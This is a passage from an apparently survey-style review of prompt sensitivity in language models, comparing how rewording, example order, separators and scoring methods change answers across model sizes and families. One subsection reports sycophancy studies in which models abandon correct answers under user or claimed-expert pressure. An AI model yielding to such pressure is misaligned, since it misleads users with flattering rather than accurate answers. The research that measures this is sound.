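Sensitivity is lower for the largest model in every series that Qin and colleagues compared by size, but it doesn't fall steadily as models grow. OLMo-2 improves between 1 and 7 billion parameters and then hardly changes. Qwen3-4B, at 1.48, is slightly steadier than Qwen3-8B. The comparison left out the first OLMo generation, in which the 1-billion-parameter base model scored 1.63 and the 7-billion-parameter one scored 1.70.

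Using a very different measure, Chatterjee and colleagues found the same reversal for those two OLMo models and the same improvement between the 7B and 13B Llama-2 models. Their results agree with Qin and colleagues' on which size is steadier for the models both studies tested, although the two studies' conclusions sound like opposites.

Model family also matters a great deal. Qwen2-1.5B scored 1.48, below the 1.62 of OLMo-2-32B, which has about twenty times as many parameters. Comparing a small model from one family with a large model from another could therefore suggest that small models swing more or that they swing less, depending on the families chosen.

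Qin and colleagues tested rewording on Dolly-15k, a collection of open-ended requests and other tasks. One request asked the model to identify the bald or balding characters in a list of names from The X-Files. The paraphrase replaced "Identify" with "Select" and "balding" with "losing their hair". The researchers also reordered the parts of the request. Larger models were again less sensitive. This is the most direct evidence that the size effect applies to wording as well as formatting, but the study measured how words contribute to a prediction, not the quality of a complete response.

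### Base and chat models

Whether chat versions are steadier than base models also depends on the measure. On ARC, Qin and colleagues found that the instruct or chat version was steadier than the base model in 14 of 15 pairs, with OLMoE, a small mixture-of-experts model, as the exception. For Llama-3-8B, the score was 1.66 for the base model and 1.47 for the instruct version, where lower is steadier. That difference is bigger than the one between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-chat. They report the same general pattern for paraphrases on Dolly-15k.

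Chatterjee and colleagues found the reverse for paraphrased open-ended requests. In all four pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the chat version was more sensitive than the base version. The difference was small for Mistral-7B (0.242 base, 0.296 instruct) but large for Llama-2-7B (0.252 base, 0.660 chat).

This conflict could come from how the two papers calculate sensitivity. Qin and colleagues rescale the contributions within each prompt, so a model doesn't score higher merely because its probabilities are more extreme, while Chatterjee and colleagues compare the probabilities directly. If a chat model puts most of its probability on one opening for a response and a paraphrase shifts it to another, the original response can become very unlikely even though both are good. The models in each published pair also differ in several stages of training, so the controlled training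 experiments covered later give better evidence about the cause.

### Solved examples help larger models more

Adding a solved example to the prompt reduces sensitivity to rewording in small models too. On MMLU, Chatterjee and colleagues found that one example lowered Llama-2-7B's sensitivity to paraphrases from 0.160 to 0.035, and the chat version's from 0.135 to 0.064. A second and third example brought no further improvement.

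Larger models seem to benefit more from examples in the prompt. Zhuo and colleagues tested four Qwen1.5 models, from 7 to 110 billion parameters, with zero to seven examples. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the four had similar sensitivity without examples. As the number of examples grew, the larger models became less sensitive than the smaller ones, and the same happened on ARC's harder questions. A size effect may therefore appear in a study that uses several examples but not in one that uses none. The open-ended requests in Cao and colleagues' study contained no examples, like most requests from ordinary users.

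### Rewording can change which model ranks first

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) found in *State of What Art?* that comparisons of models are often unreliable because a new wording can change models' scores by different amounts. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, mostly with automatically generated instructions that a person had checked. The 25 tasks in their main analysis had about 200 valid wordings each.

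On one reasoning task, the 11-billion-parameter model T0pp ranked first with one wording and ninth with another. On a simple language task, Alpaca-7B and Alpaca-13B ranked among the best models with one wording and last with another. In 15 of the 25 tasks, at least two wordings produced rankings that mostly contradicted each other. Some 200 wordings make about 20,000 possible pairs, so this count reflects extreme cases rather than the typical difference between two randomly chosen wordings.

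To measure the typical case, Mizrahi and colleagues calculated how well the model rankings from all wordings agreed, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on fifteen harder reasoning tasks. The reasoning prompts included an example of the answer format, which may have raised agreement. But only the 11 largest of the 16 models in the main evaluation received those prompts, so the difference can't be attributed to the example alone.

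The same edit can even help one size of model and hurt another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-Large (780 million parameters) by 28% on average but raised that of Flan-T5-XL (3 billion) by 46%. For open-ended requests, Cao and colleagues found that the three Llama-2 models shared the same worst phrasing only 2% of the time. A prompt tuned on a large model may therefore be a poor choice for a smaller model in the same family.

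Rewording can also raise scores, but the size of the gain is a poor measure of sensitivity. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, reports average gains of 6.4% in title generation and 6.3% in summarization from reworded instructions. *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (2024), a section of that thesis, calculates the median gain only from rewordings that beat the original prompt, so even a model whose scores varied at random would show a gain.

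Some of the gains also reflect how strictly the scoring compares words. In one example, the original prompt produced the title "Good Value Cat Food", which scored 0.33 for its overlap with the reference title. Changing the form of one word in the prompt produced "Great Value", which scored 1.00.

### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the five main studies on the points most likely to explain their results.

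| Study | Model generation | Tasks | Measure | Comparison of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Llama 2, Gemma 1.1 | Open-ended | Judged quality, per request | Within families: no benefit |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | Llama 2, first OLMo | Both kinds | Probability of the response, per item | Within families: benefit for Llama, reverse for OLMo |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Llama 3, Qwen1.5 | Both kinds | Correctness or judged quality, per item | Within and across families: mixed |
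| Qin and colleagues | Llama 2 to Qwen3 | Mostly multiple choice | Contributions of words, per item | Within families: benefit in most |
| Mizrahi and colleagues | T5, first LLaMA and others | Mostly short answers | Accuracy on the whole task | Rankings across families, no test of size |

The four studies that compare model sizes all measure sensitivity item by item, so a difference between per-item and average measures can't explain why their results conflict. That difference does help explain why the gaps in Cao and colleagues' study look so large compared with those in formatting studies, which measure how much accuracy varies over a whole dataset.

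Model generation doesn't explain much by itself either. Larger Llama-2 models were steadier than smaller ones in the studies by Qin and colleagues and by Chatterjee and colleagues, but not in the one by Cao and colleagues. Generation does limit what we can conclude about current models, because only Qin and colleagues tested a family as recent as Qwen3, and they did not judge the quality of full responses.

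The choice of model family explains more. Larger models are less steady in OLMo's first generation but steadier in Qwen2.5. Zhuo and colleagues' broad claim about larger models also relies heavily on Llama-3-70B, while the Qwen1.5 models they tested show little difference when the prompt contains no examples.

The remaining disagreement, over Llama 2, most likely comes from the combination of task and measure. A question with a fixed answer has the same correct response under every wording, but an open-ended request has many acceptable responses, and a paraphrase can change which of them fits best. Chatterjee and colleagues' paraphrases of "How much do you know about Buddhism?" include "Are you familiar with the principles of Buddhism?" and "Can you share your knowledge of Buddhism with me?" A short "yes" answers the first, but the second calls for an explanation. A model that responds differently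 to these two prompts is following the wording correctly, yet the difference raises its measured prompt sensitivity. If larger models pick up such distinctions more often, this could hide some of the stability they gain elsewhere.

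## Does the order of examples matter less to larger models?

Larger models are usually less sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt, but recent evidence comes mostly from comparing small models with each other, and much of the difference comes from a few tasks. Solved examples tend to make a model less sensitive to a prompt's wording, and Qin and colleagues found the same for its formatting, but the order of the examples can also change the model's answers.

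### Twenty-four orders of four examples

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic study of example order in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*. They used eleven text classification tasks, including SST-2 (is this film review positive or negative?) and Subj (is this sentence subjective or objective?). Most prompts contained four solved examples, which have 24 possible orders. The researchers tested all 24 orders for each of five random sets of examples, on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters.

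The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 classified over 90% of the film reviews correctly with a good order of the four examples, but did little better than guessing with a bad one. The table compares the average score over all orders with the average over the four best. The last column is the standard deviation in percentage points, averaged over the eleven tasks.

| Model | SST-2, all orders | SST-2, best four | Subj, all orders | Subj, best four | Average deviation |
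|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B | 58.9% | 73.5% | 52.1% | 55.2% | 5.9 |
| GPT-2 0.3B | 61.0% | 85.5% | 54.4% | 79.4% | 7.6 |
| GPT-2 0.8B | 74.5% | 88.9% | 56.4% | 76.6% | 9.0 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 66.8% | 86.1% | 59.7% | 79.9% | 7.0 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 78.0% | 89.8% | 49.1% | 60.3% | 6.3 |
| GPT-3 175B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 71.2% | 81.1% | 2.4 |

The largest model is by far the least sensitive to example order on average. Its best orders beat its average by less than a point on film reviews, but by ten points on Subj. Among the five smaller models, deviation first rises with size and then falls. The smallest model looks fairly steady partly because its accuracy is close to chance on several tasks, whatever the order.

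The figures for the 175B model are less certain than the others because cost limited Lu and colleagues to two sets of examples and twelve orders of each. The deviations also reflect differences between sets of examples, not just their order.

A good order for one model was often a bad one for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5B model and 51.6% with the 0.8B model. When Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for the 2.7B and 175B models had a correlation of only 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. Testing orders on a small model is therefore almost no help in choosing one for a large model.

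Most of the bad orders made a model give nearly every input the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to find better orders without extra labeled data. They had the model write new inputs in the style of the examples and label them under each order, then kept the four orders whose labels were most evenly distributed. On film reviews, this raised the 0.8B model's average accuracy from 74.5% to 84.8% but left the 175B model's at 93.9%.

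### Three preferences that distort the answer

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, explained why a model might favor one label. Working mainly with GPT-3, they identified three preferences:

- **Frequent labels.** If most of the examples are positive, the model says "positive" too often.
- **Recent labels.** The model tends to repeat the labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and one negative, GPT-3 2.7B called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although half were positive.
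- **Common words.** The model prefers labels that were common in its training text. When sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common classes, GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

Of the three preferences, only the one for recent labels directly explains the effect of order, because reordering the examples changes neither how many there are of each label nor how common the label words are. The other two can make the effect worse. A model that already favors "positive" can end up giving that answer every time if the last example is also positive. For GPT-3 2.7B, reversing the order of the two examples in a prompt lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

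### Calibration in numbers

Zhao and colleagues correct for all three preferences at once by measuring the model's lean on an input that has no content. Take a prompt with two examples, "Subpar acting" (negative) and then "Beautiful film" (positive). The correction has four steps:

1. Enter "N/A" in place of a review. GPT-3 gives "positive" a probability of 61.8% and "negative" 38.2%, though neither label fits better than the other.
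2. Enter the real review. Suppose the model gives 58% for "positive" and 42% for "negative". Without correction, the answer is "positive".
3. Divide each probability by the "N/A" probability for the same label. This gives 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 for "positive" and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10 for "negative".
4. Choose the label with the higher result, which is now "negative".

With two labels, this amounts to raising the cutoff for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%. Suppose that with the examples reversed, the probability of "positive" is 35% for "N/A" and 30% for the review. The uncorrected answer is then "negative", so the two orders disagree. The corrected scores are 0.30 / 0.35 = 0.86 for "positive" and 0.70 / 0.65 = 1.08 for "negative", so both orders give "negative" after calibration.

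Zhao and colleagues average the probabilities from three empty inputs. Their method doesn't need a batch of real questions, unlike Batch Calibration, the similar method described earlier.

Their results suggest that these preferences can hide an advantage of larger models. With four examples, the deviation averaged over six classification tasks was 9.4 points for GPT-3 2.7B and 9.8 for GPT-3 175B. Calibration lowered these to 7.7 and 3.8. Much of the larger model's variation apparently came from a preference for certain labels, which calibration can remove, while more of the smaller model's variation had other causes. These deviations were measured across five sets of examples, each in an arbitrary order, so they don't isolate the effect of order. When Lu and colleagues applied the same calibration to every order of one set of examples, GPT-2 1.5B became much more accurate, but its accuracy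 still varied widely.

### Newer model families

Few recent studies measure order effects at several sizes of one model family. In the most extensive, *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) took ten sets of examples per task, tried ten random orders of each, and calculated the standard deviation across orders separately for each set. This separates the effect of order from the effect of choosing different examples. The prompts had 8 to 28 examples.

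The table shows the deviation in percentage points, averaged over seven tasks and separately for two of them, AG News (identifying the topic of a news story) and GSM8K (grade-school math problems).

| Model | Seven tasks | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.2 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 2.2 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.0 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
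| Gemma 2 9B | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.8 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are slightly less sensitive to example order, and the averages support this in three of the four families. But much of the difference comes from AG News, where the smallest models vary about four to five times as much as the largest. Without that task, the two first-generation Gemma models are almost equal, at 1.6 and 1.7 points. On the math problems, only Llama clearly becomes less sensitive with size.

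Llama 3.1 8B has the highest average deviation because of two tasks. One is DBPedia, the encyclopedia task with 14 classes, where its deviation was 8.8 points and its average accuracy was 33%, compared with 78% for the 3B model. The other is to identify the location of a news story. Without these two tasks, the average deviation of the Llama models falls with size, from 2.0 to 1.6 to 1.3 points.

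Order mattered nearly as much as the choice of examples. Across all the models, changing the order gave an average deviation of 2.0 points, and changing the examples gave 2.3. Li and colleagues could usually find a good order by testing up to 128 orders on labeled data, and about 250 items were enough. On DBPedia, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to 64%. The chosen orders didn't carry over between tasks. The best order for GSM8K did no better than a random one on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the best order for MATH did no better than a random one on GSM8K.

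All the models in the table are small. Li and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 nano, but no other size from either family, so their study can't show whether a 70-billion-parameter model is less sensitive to example order than an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family.

### Prompts with hundreds of examples

Many current models accept prompts long enough for hundreds or thousands of examples. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) studied such prompts, mostly with models of about 7 billion parameters. On all five classification datasets, shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as shuffling ten. Adding examples to the prompt can therefore make a small model much less sensitive to their order without changing its parameters.

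This holds for random orders, but not when examples are grouped by label. A version of Llama-2-7B lost 25.7 points of accuracy when Bertsch and colleagues grouped 1,169 examples this way. Grouping did little harm in short prompts because they had so few examples per label. Someone who copies examples from a spreadsheet sorted by category could create this problem by accident.

There is less evidence for large models. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on translation, summarization, reasoning and classification. Average scores differed by less than a point whether the examples most similar to the question came first, came last or were in random positions. Sorting by similarity therefore had no general benefit in these tests, but two random orders could still produce different scores on a single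 task.

Order may have a different effect when the examples are worked solutions to reasoning problems rather than labels. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that order matters more as the number of worked solutions grows. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy, in points, over five random orders.

| Model and task | 16 examples | 32 examples | 64 examples | 90 or 128 examples |
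|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | 3.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, geometry | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The deviation rises steadily only for Qwen2.5 14B, and for Qwen3-14B it ends slightly below where it started. Five orders give only a rough estimate of a deviation. Still, the results suggest that the benefit of long prompts in classification doesn't extend to reasoning, since none of the four models became clearly less sensitive to order. The two Qwen3 models, which ran in thinking mode, have similar deviations up to 64 examples, and the larger one has a smaller deviation at 128.

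The source of the solutions made a bigger difference. When Chung and colleagues replaced the dataset's geometry solutions with ones Llama 3.1 8B had written, the model's deviation fell to between 0.7 and 1.6 points, and its accuracy rose at every prompt length. They argue that a model learns more reliably from reasoning it can easily follow.

### The character between examples

Even when the examples and their order are fixed, the character that separates the examples can change a model's score. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 separators, including a line break, a comma, "#" and "&". They used three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC's harder science questions and CommonsenseQA. On MMLU, scores with the best and worst separators differed by 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. Su and colleagues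 could put any of the models they compared in first place by choosing the separator.

They conclude from one pair of models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, that size doesn't help. They also tested a simple remedy, a line in the prompt that names the separator. The table gives the spreads in points with and without that line, calculated from the scores they list for each separator.

| Test | 8B | 70B | 8B, separator named | 70B, separator named |
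|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 18.3 | 16.1 | 17.5 | 16.5 |
| ARC | 5.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29.1 | 40.0 | 46.4 | 17.9 |

Without the extra line naming the separator, the larger model has a narrower spread on two tests and a wider one on CommonsenseQA, the result that Su and colleagues emphasize. But the 8B model averaged only 30% on CommonsenseQA and did poorly with most separators, which limited how far its score could fall. Naming the separator raised the 8B model's average to 58% and widened its spread, because it helped much more with some separators than with others. The 70B model's average rose from 52% to 78%, and its spread fell by more than half. With the separator named, the larger model has a narrower spread on all three tests, although the difference on MMLU is only one point.

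Su and colleagues also report a 45.6-point spread for GPT-4o on MMLU, from 33.0% accuracy with "?" as the separator to 78.6% with "@", but 28 of the 30 separators gave at least 61%. GPT-4o wrote out its answers and a program searched the text for the chosen letter, whereas the open models' scores came from the probabilities of the options. Some of GPT-4o's lowest scores may therefore reflect answers the program failed to recognize.

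## Why do answers swing, and how much of the swing comes from the scoring?

A model scores possible answers, and its answer changes when a new prompt shifts those scores enough for another answer to overtake the preferred one. Larger models tend to have bigger leads between their preferred answer and the rest, so their answers can stay the same even when a prompt shifts their scores as much as a smaller model's. But some of the swing in published results comes from scoring that doesn't recognize a correct answer in an unexpected form. In some tests, this accounts for most of the measured swing.

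### Margins and shifts

The margin is how far the model's preferred answer is ahead of the runner-up, measured here as the difference between the natural logarithms of their probabilities. A margin of 0 is a tie, and a margin of 2 means the preferred answer is about seven times as likely. If a change of prompt shifts the difference toward the runner-up by more than the original margin, the answer flips.

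In this invented example, two models answer a question with two options, and the same rewording shifts both models' scores by 1.0 toward the wrong option.

| | Margin before | Shift | Margin after | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.4 | −1.0 | −0.6 | 60%, then 35% |
| Large model | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 88%, then 73% |

The rewording shifts both models' scores equally, but only the small model's answer flips. A large model could also be steadier because rewording shifts its scores less. With a margin of only 0.4, it would still keep its answer if the shift were 0.3. Flip rates can't distinguish wide margins from small shifts. Measures based on probabilities, like the one Chatterjee and colleagues used, detect shifts even when no answer flips, which is one reason they can rank models differently than flip rates do.

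*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) reports that when two options were nearly tied, tiny numerical differences between graphics processors could change the chosen answer, even if the prompt stayed the same.

Tests on real models support the account. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed apostrophes or accents from French questions, or added typing errors, changing up to about 10% of the words. In all six models, answers changed from correct to wrong most often in the quarter of questions with the smallest margins. The table shows the effect of the heavier edits. Log loss is the average of −log P(correct answer), so it rises when the model gives the correct answer less probability.

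| Model | Original accuracy | Loss of accuracy (points) | Rise in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 1.8 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.4% | 1.3 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.7% | 0.7 | 0.023 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.4% | 1.3 | 0.007 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.9% | 1.2 | 0.017 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.7% | 0.6 | 0.024 |

In both families, the largest model loses the least accuracy, but at least one smaller model has a smaller rise in log loss. In Gemma-3, the largest model's log loss rises the most. One would expect this if the edits still move a large model's scores but its wider margins keep more of its answers from changing. The changes are small, though, and none of Gemma's are statistically significant.

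The shift isn't the same for every question. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about images, with and without an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. The new margin was roughly a linear function of the old one:

new margin ≈ a × old margin + b

A positive margin means "yes". For LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about which objects an image contains, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. A margin of 1 therefore becomes −0.5, and the answer flips to "no". A margin of 4 becomes 1.15, so the answer stays "yes" even though the margin moved nearly twice as far. With these values, a "yes" stays "yes" with the passage only if its original margin was above about 1.9.

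Their results for two sizes of Qwen2-VL show that the larger model doesn't always change fewer answers. When the passage simply followed the question, the 2-billion-parameter model changed 3% to 21% of its answers, depending on the test, and the 7-billion-parameter model changed 3% to 4%. But when a line introduced the passage as a caption "possibly related to the image", the larger model changed more answers on all four tests, up to 42%. That line gives the model a reason to use the passage, so some of these changes may come from following the prompt.

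### Pressure to change a correct answer

Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user, provides the most direct test of whether size works through margins or shifts. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) gave 56 open models, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, questions with one correct and one plausible wrong option, then repeated each question with pressure toward the wrong option. They counted only the questions that the model answered correctly without pressure.

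A claim that an expert supported the wrong option flipped 55% of answers, averaged over all the models. A user who was "very unsure" but leaned toward the wrong option flipped 17%. Details about the user that didn't support either option flipped less than 1%.

For any two models answering the same question, the difference in their margins under pressure splits into two parts:

difference under pressure = difference in original margins + difference in shifts

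The table compares the smallest and largest models in each family. A positive value in the second row means pressure moved the larger model less. The first three rows are medians, so they don't add up exactly.

| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in original margin | +2.88 | +7.68 |
| Difference in shift | −0.85 | +1.44 |
| Difference in margin under pressure | +2.19 | +9.55 |
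| Cases where the larger model has the higher margin under pressure | 81.0% | 94.1% |
| Flip rate as size increases | no clear trend | falls |

Wider margins account for most of the larger models' advantage. Among base models, pressure typically moves the larger model's scores slightly more, but its wider margin more than offsets this. Larger instruction-tuned models have wider margins, and pressure also moves their scores less.

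The larger base model kept the higher margin in 81.0% of cases, yet the flip rate of base models showed no significant trend with size. Both can be true because a flip depends only on whether the margin crosses zero. If pressure leaves one model with a margin of 3 and another with a margin of 6, both keep their answer. The choice of questions may also hide some of the improvement, because each model's flip rate covers only the questions it can answer. A larger model's rate therefore includes harder questions that a smaller model never got right. On questions that both could answer, the larger base models kept 716 answers that the smaller ones lost, and the smaller ones kept 129 that the larger ones lost.

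De Marez and colleagues also compared base and instruction-tuned models of the same size. Instruction tuning raised the median margin by 10.75 and lowered the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%. Pressure moved the tuned models' scores further, but those scores were already spread nearly four times as widely. Relative to that spread, the tuned models were no more or less responsive to pressure than the base models. The comparison used only 87 different questions, and the benefit wasn't reliable in small models. In six of 23 pairs, the tuned model was more vulnerable to the most effective kind of pressure, and five of those six pairs had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

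Pressure always pushes a model toward one wrong answer, whereas a paraphrase can push it either way. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rewording the options of Spanish science questions flipped a 1-billion-parameter model's answers 126 times in one direction and 124 times in the other, so its accuracy barely changed. The sycophancy results therefore show that larger models have wider margins, but they don't measure how far an ordinary paraphrase shifts those models' scores.

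### A limit on the shift

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* addresses the shift directly by deriving a limit on how much a change of prompt can alter the probability of an answer. A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the prompt at that stage. Suppose two equivalent prompts have the hidden states h₀ and h₁. If they are close together, the change in an answer's log probability is approximately the slope times the distance moved:

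change in log P(answer) ≈ gradient · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient lists how quickly the log probability changes as each number in h₀ changes. The product is largest when the hidden state moves exactly in the gradient's direction, so it can't exceed the two lengths multiplied together:

|change in log P(answer)| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

This limits the shift but gives no information about the margin. The margin would have to exceed the sum of the limits for the two competing answers to guarantee that an answer won't flip.

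In practice, the limit is too high to guarantee much. For Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across these layers, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. The paper contrasts this with an image classifier, which moves pictures of the same kind of object closer together over most of its layers.

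A high limit allows a large change but doesn't cause one. The formula is also an approximation that holds for small movements, and a distance of 70 may be too large. The paper therefore also tests the effect of replacing one prompt's hidden state with another's. For Qwen1.5-4B, the log probability of the correct answer differed between prompts by an average of 2.49, a factor of 12 in probability. Replacing the hidden state three quarters of the way through the model reduced the difference to 0.73. This confirms that the distance matters, though making two prompts' hidden states more alike would almost always bring the model's outputs closer together.

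The largest of the 11 models has 4 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about large models. Within each series, models with a higher average limit tended to score higher on Zhuo and colleagues' sensitivity measure. But each series has only two or three models, and any two points fit a line perfectly, so this is weak evidence of a relationship.

In the Qwen1.5 and Llama models, size affected which half of the template mattered more. In the smaller Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 models, replacing a word in the second half moved the hidden state more than replacing one in the first half. In the largest Qwen1.5 model, the first half mattered more, and in the larger Llama model the two halves mattered about equally. The older GPT-2 and Pythia models showed no such pattern. Typing errors usually moved the hidden state more than stray spaces, punctuation and capitals did, probably because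 a misspelled word breaks into different tokens. Paraphrases moved it least.

### Correct answers that the scoring misses

Some of the measured swing comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates and scored the results in two ways. The usual method compared the probabilities of the options for multiple-choice questions and applied fixed rules to the model's text for other tasks. The second method let the model write its answer and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether it matched the correct one.

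On ARC's harder science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Older models showed the same effect. For Llama-2-7B-chat, the standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 with the judge, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%.

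The templates suggest why. One specifies the answer format as "I have chosen option" followed by the choice, another specifies "Your choice:", and some label the options with numbers instead of letters. A model that is about to write "I have chosen option B" may give the bare letter "B" a low probability as its first word, even though its answer is B. Fixed scoring rules can also mark down a correct answer. On one reading test, "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference answer is "50 years", because the program counts matching words.

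Seleznyov and colleagues had found the opposite, with steadier results from ranking probabilities than from generated text. The two studies don't conflict, because their prompts and scoring differed. Seleznyov and colleagues' prompts included two solved examples showing the model how to answer, and their program required generated answers to match exactly. The multiple-choice templates of Hua and colleagues had no examples, and the judge accepted an answer in any form. In both studies, results were steadier when the scoring method suited the form in which the model was likely to answer. Gemma 2 9B also had the highest deviation in Seleznyov and colleagues' greedy-decoding test, and some of its answers marked wrong may have been correct but in an unexpected form.

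Some of the instability remains when the judge scores the answers. The next table shows how well the models' rankings agreed between templates, where 1 means identical rankings. The last column comes from human graders, who checked one model's answers to 50 questions per test under all 12 templates.

| Test | Ranking agreement, usual scoring | Ranking agreement, judge | Questions with the same result under all templates |
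|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The first three rows compare four open models, and the MATH row compares all seven. On MATH, the fixed rules can match different ways of writing the same expression, and their rankings were as stable as the judge's. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the rankings remained fairly unstable even with the judge, and nearly half of the questions had different results under different templates.

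Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of scoring. Their evidence supports this for average accuracy on several tests, but not for individual questions. Across all six tests, the graders marked 27% of questions correct under some templates and incorrect under others. The study also doesn't show whether the artifact is worse for small models, because its four open models all have between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

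Judges can be sensitive to wording as well. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two models compare the same ten pairs of responses under two wordings of the judging instructions. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both wordings for eight pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini for seven. Ten pairs is a very small sample. Choosing the better of two responses is also harder than checking an answer against a reference, so the problem is more serious for studies of open-ended requests, like the one by Cao and colleagues, than for Hua and colleagues' results.

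A more tolerant scorer isn't always the right choice. If another program has to read the model's output, an answer in the wrong format is a real failure, even if a person would accept it.

### Two kinds of likelihood scoring

The scoring method can also change how much size appears to matter. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) tested 95 models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters on almost 89,000 multiple-choice questions. One test asked the model for the letter of the correct option. The other turned each option into a plain statement, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and checked which statement was most predictable to the model.

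Accuracy rose steeply with model size when the models chose a letter, but only slightly when they ranked statements. Many small models did better at ranking statements, while large models did much better at choosing a letter. Instruction tuning raised accuracy on the letter test but made little difference when models ranked statements. Part of a small model's low score on ordinary questions may therefore come from difficulty choosing an option rather than from missing knowledge.

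Some likelihood scoring does show the benefit of size. Bondielli and colleagues tested 51 models by scoring the options in the usual way, with the question and all the options in the prompt. Accuracy rose with size about as fast as when the models chose a letter. Most of the studies in the earlier sections that used probabilities scored answers this way, so the weak trend for statements doesn't apply to them.

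Bondielli and colleagues measured accuracy, not prompt sensitivity. But for most models, the best and second-best statements were almost equally predictable, so a slight rewording might easily change their order.

### Ceilings and floors

As earlier results suggested, a model can look steady simply because its accuracy is close to 100% or close to zero. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show both effects in one model family in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They paraphrased grade-school math problems from GSM8K and hard factual questions from SimpleQA. They counted a question as unstable if its paraphrases led to at least two different results, such as a correct answer, a wrong one or no attempt.

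| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA unstable | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 8% | 62.7% | 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.1% | 47% | 83.1% | 32% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.7% | 43% | 90.8% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.0% | 36% | 93.2% | 21% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.0% | 38% | 94.6% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.2% | 35% | 94.2% | 16% |

On SimpleQA, the smallest model looks by far the steadiest, but it answered no questions correctly in their original wording. Among the other five, larger models are somewhat steadier, though the 14B model is an exception.

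On GSM8K, the larger models are clearly steadier, but they also make fewer errors. Averaged over all phrasings, the smallest model gets 42% of answers wrong and the largest gets 11% wrong, about a quarter as many. The largest model also has about a third as many unstable questions, so it is no steadier than we would expect from its higher accuracy.

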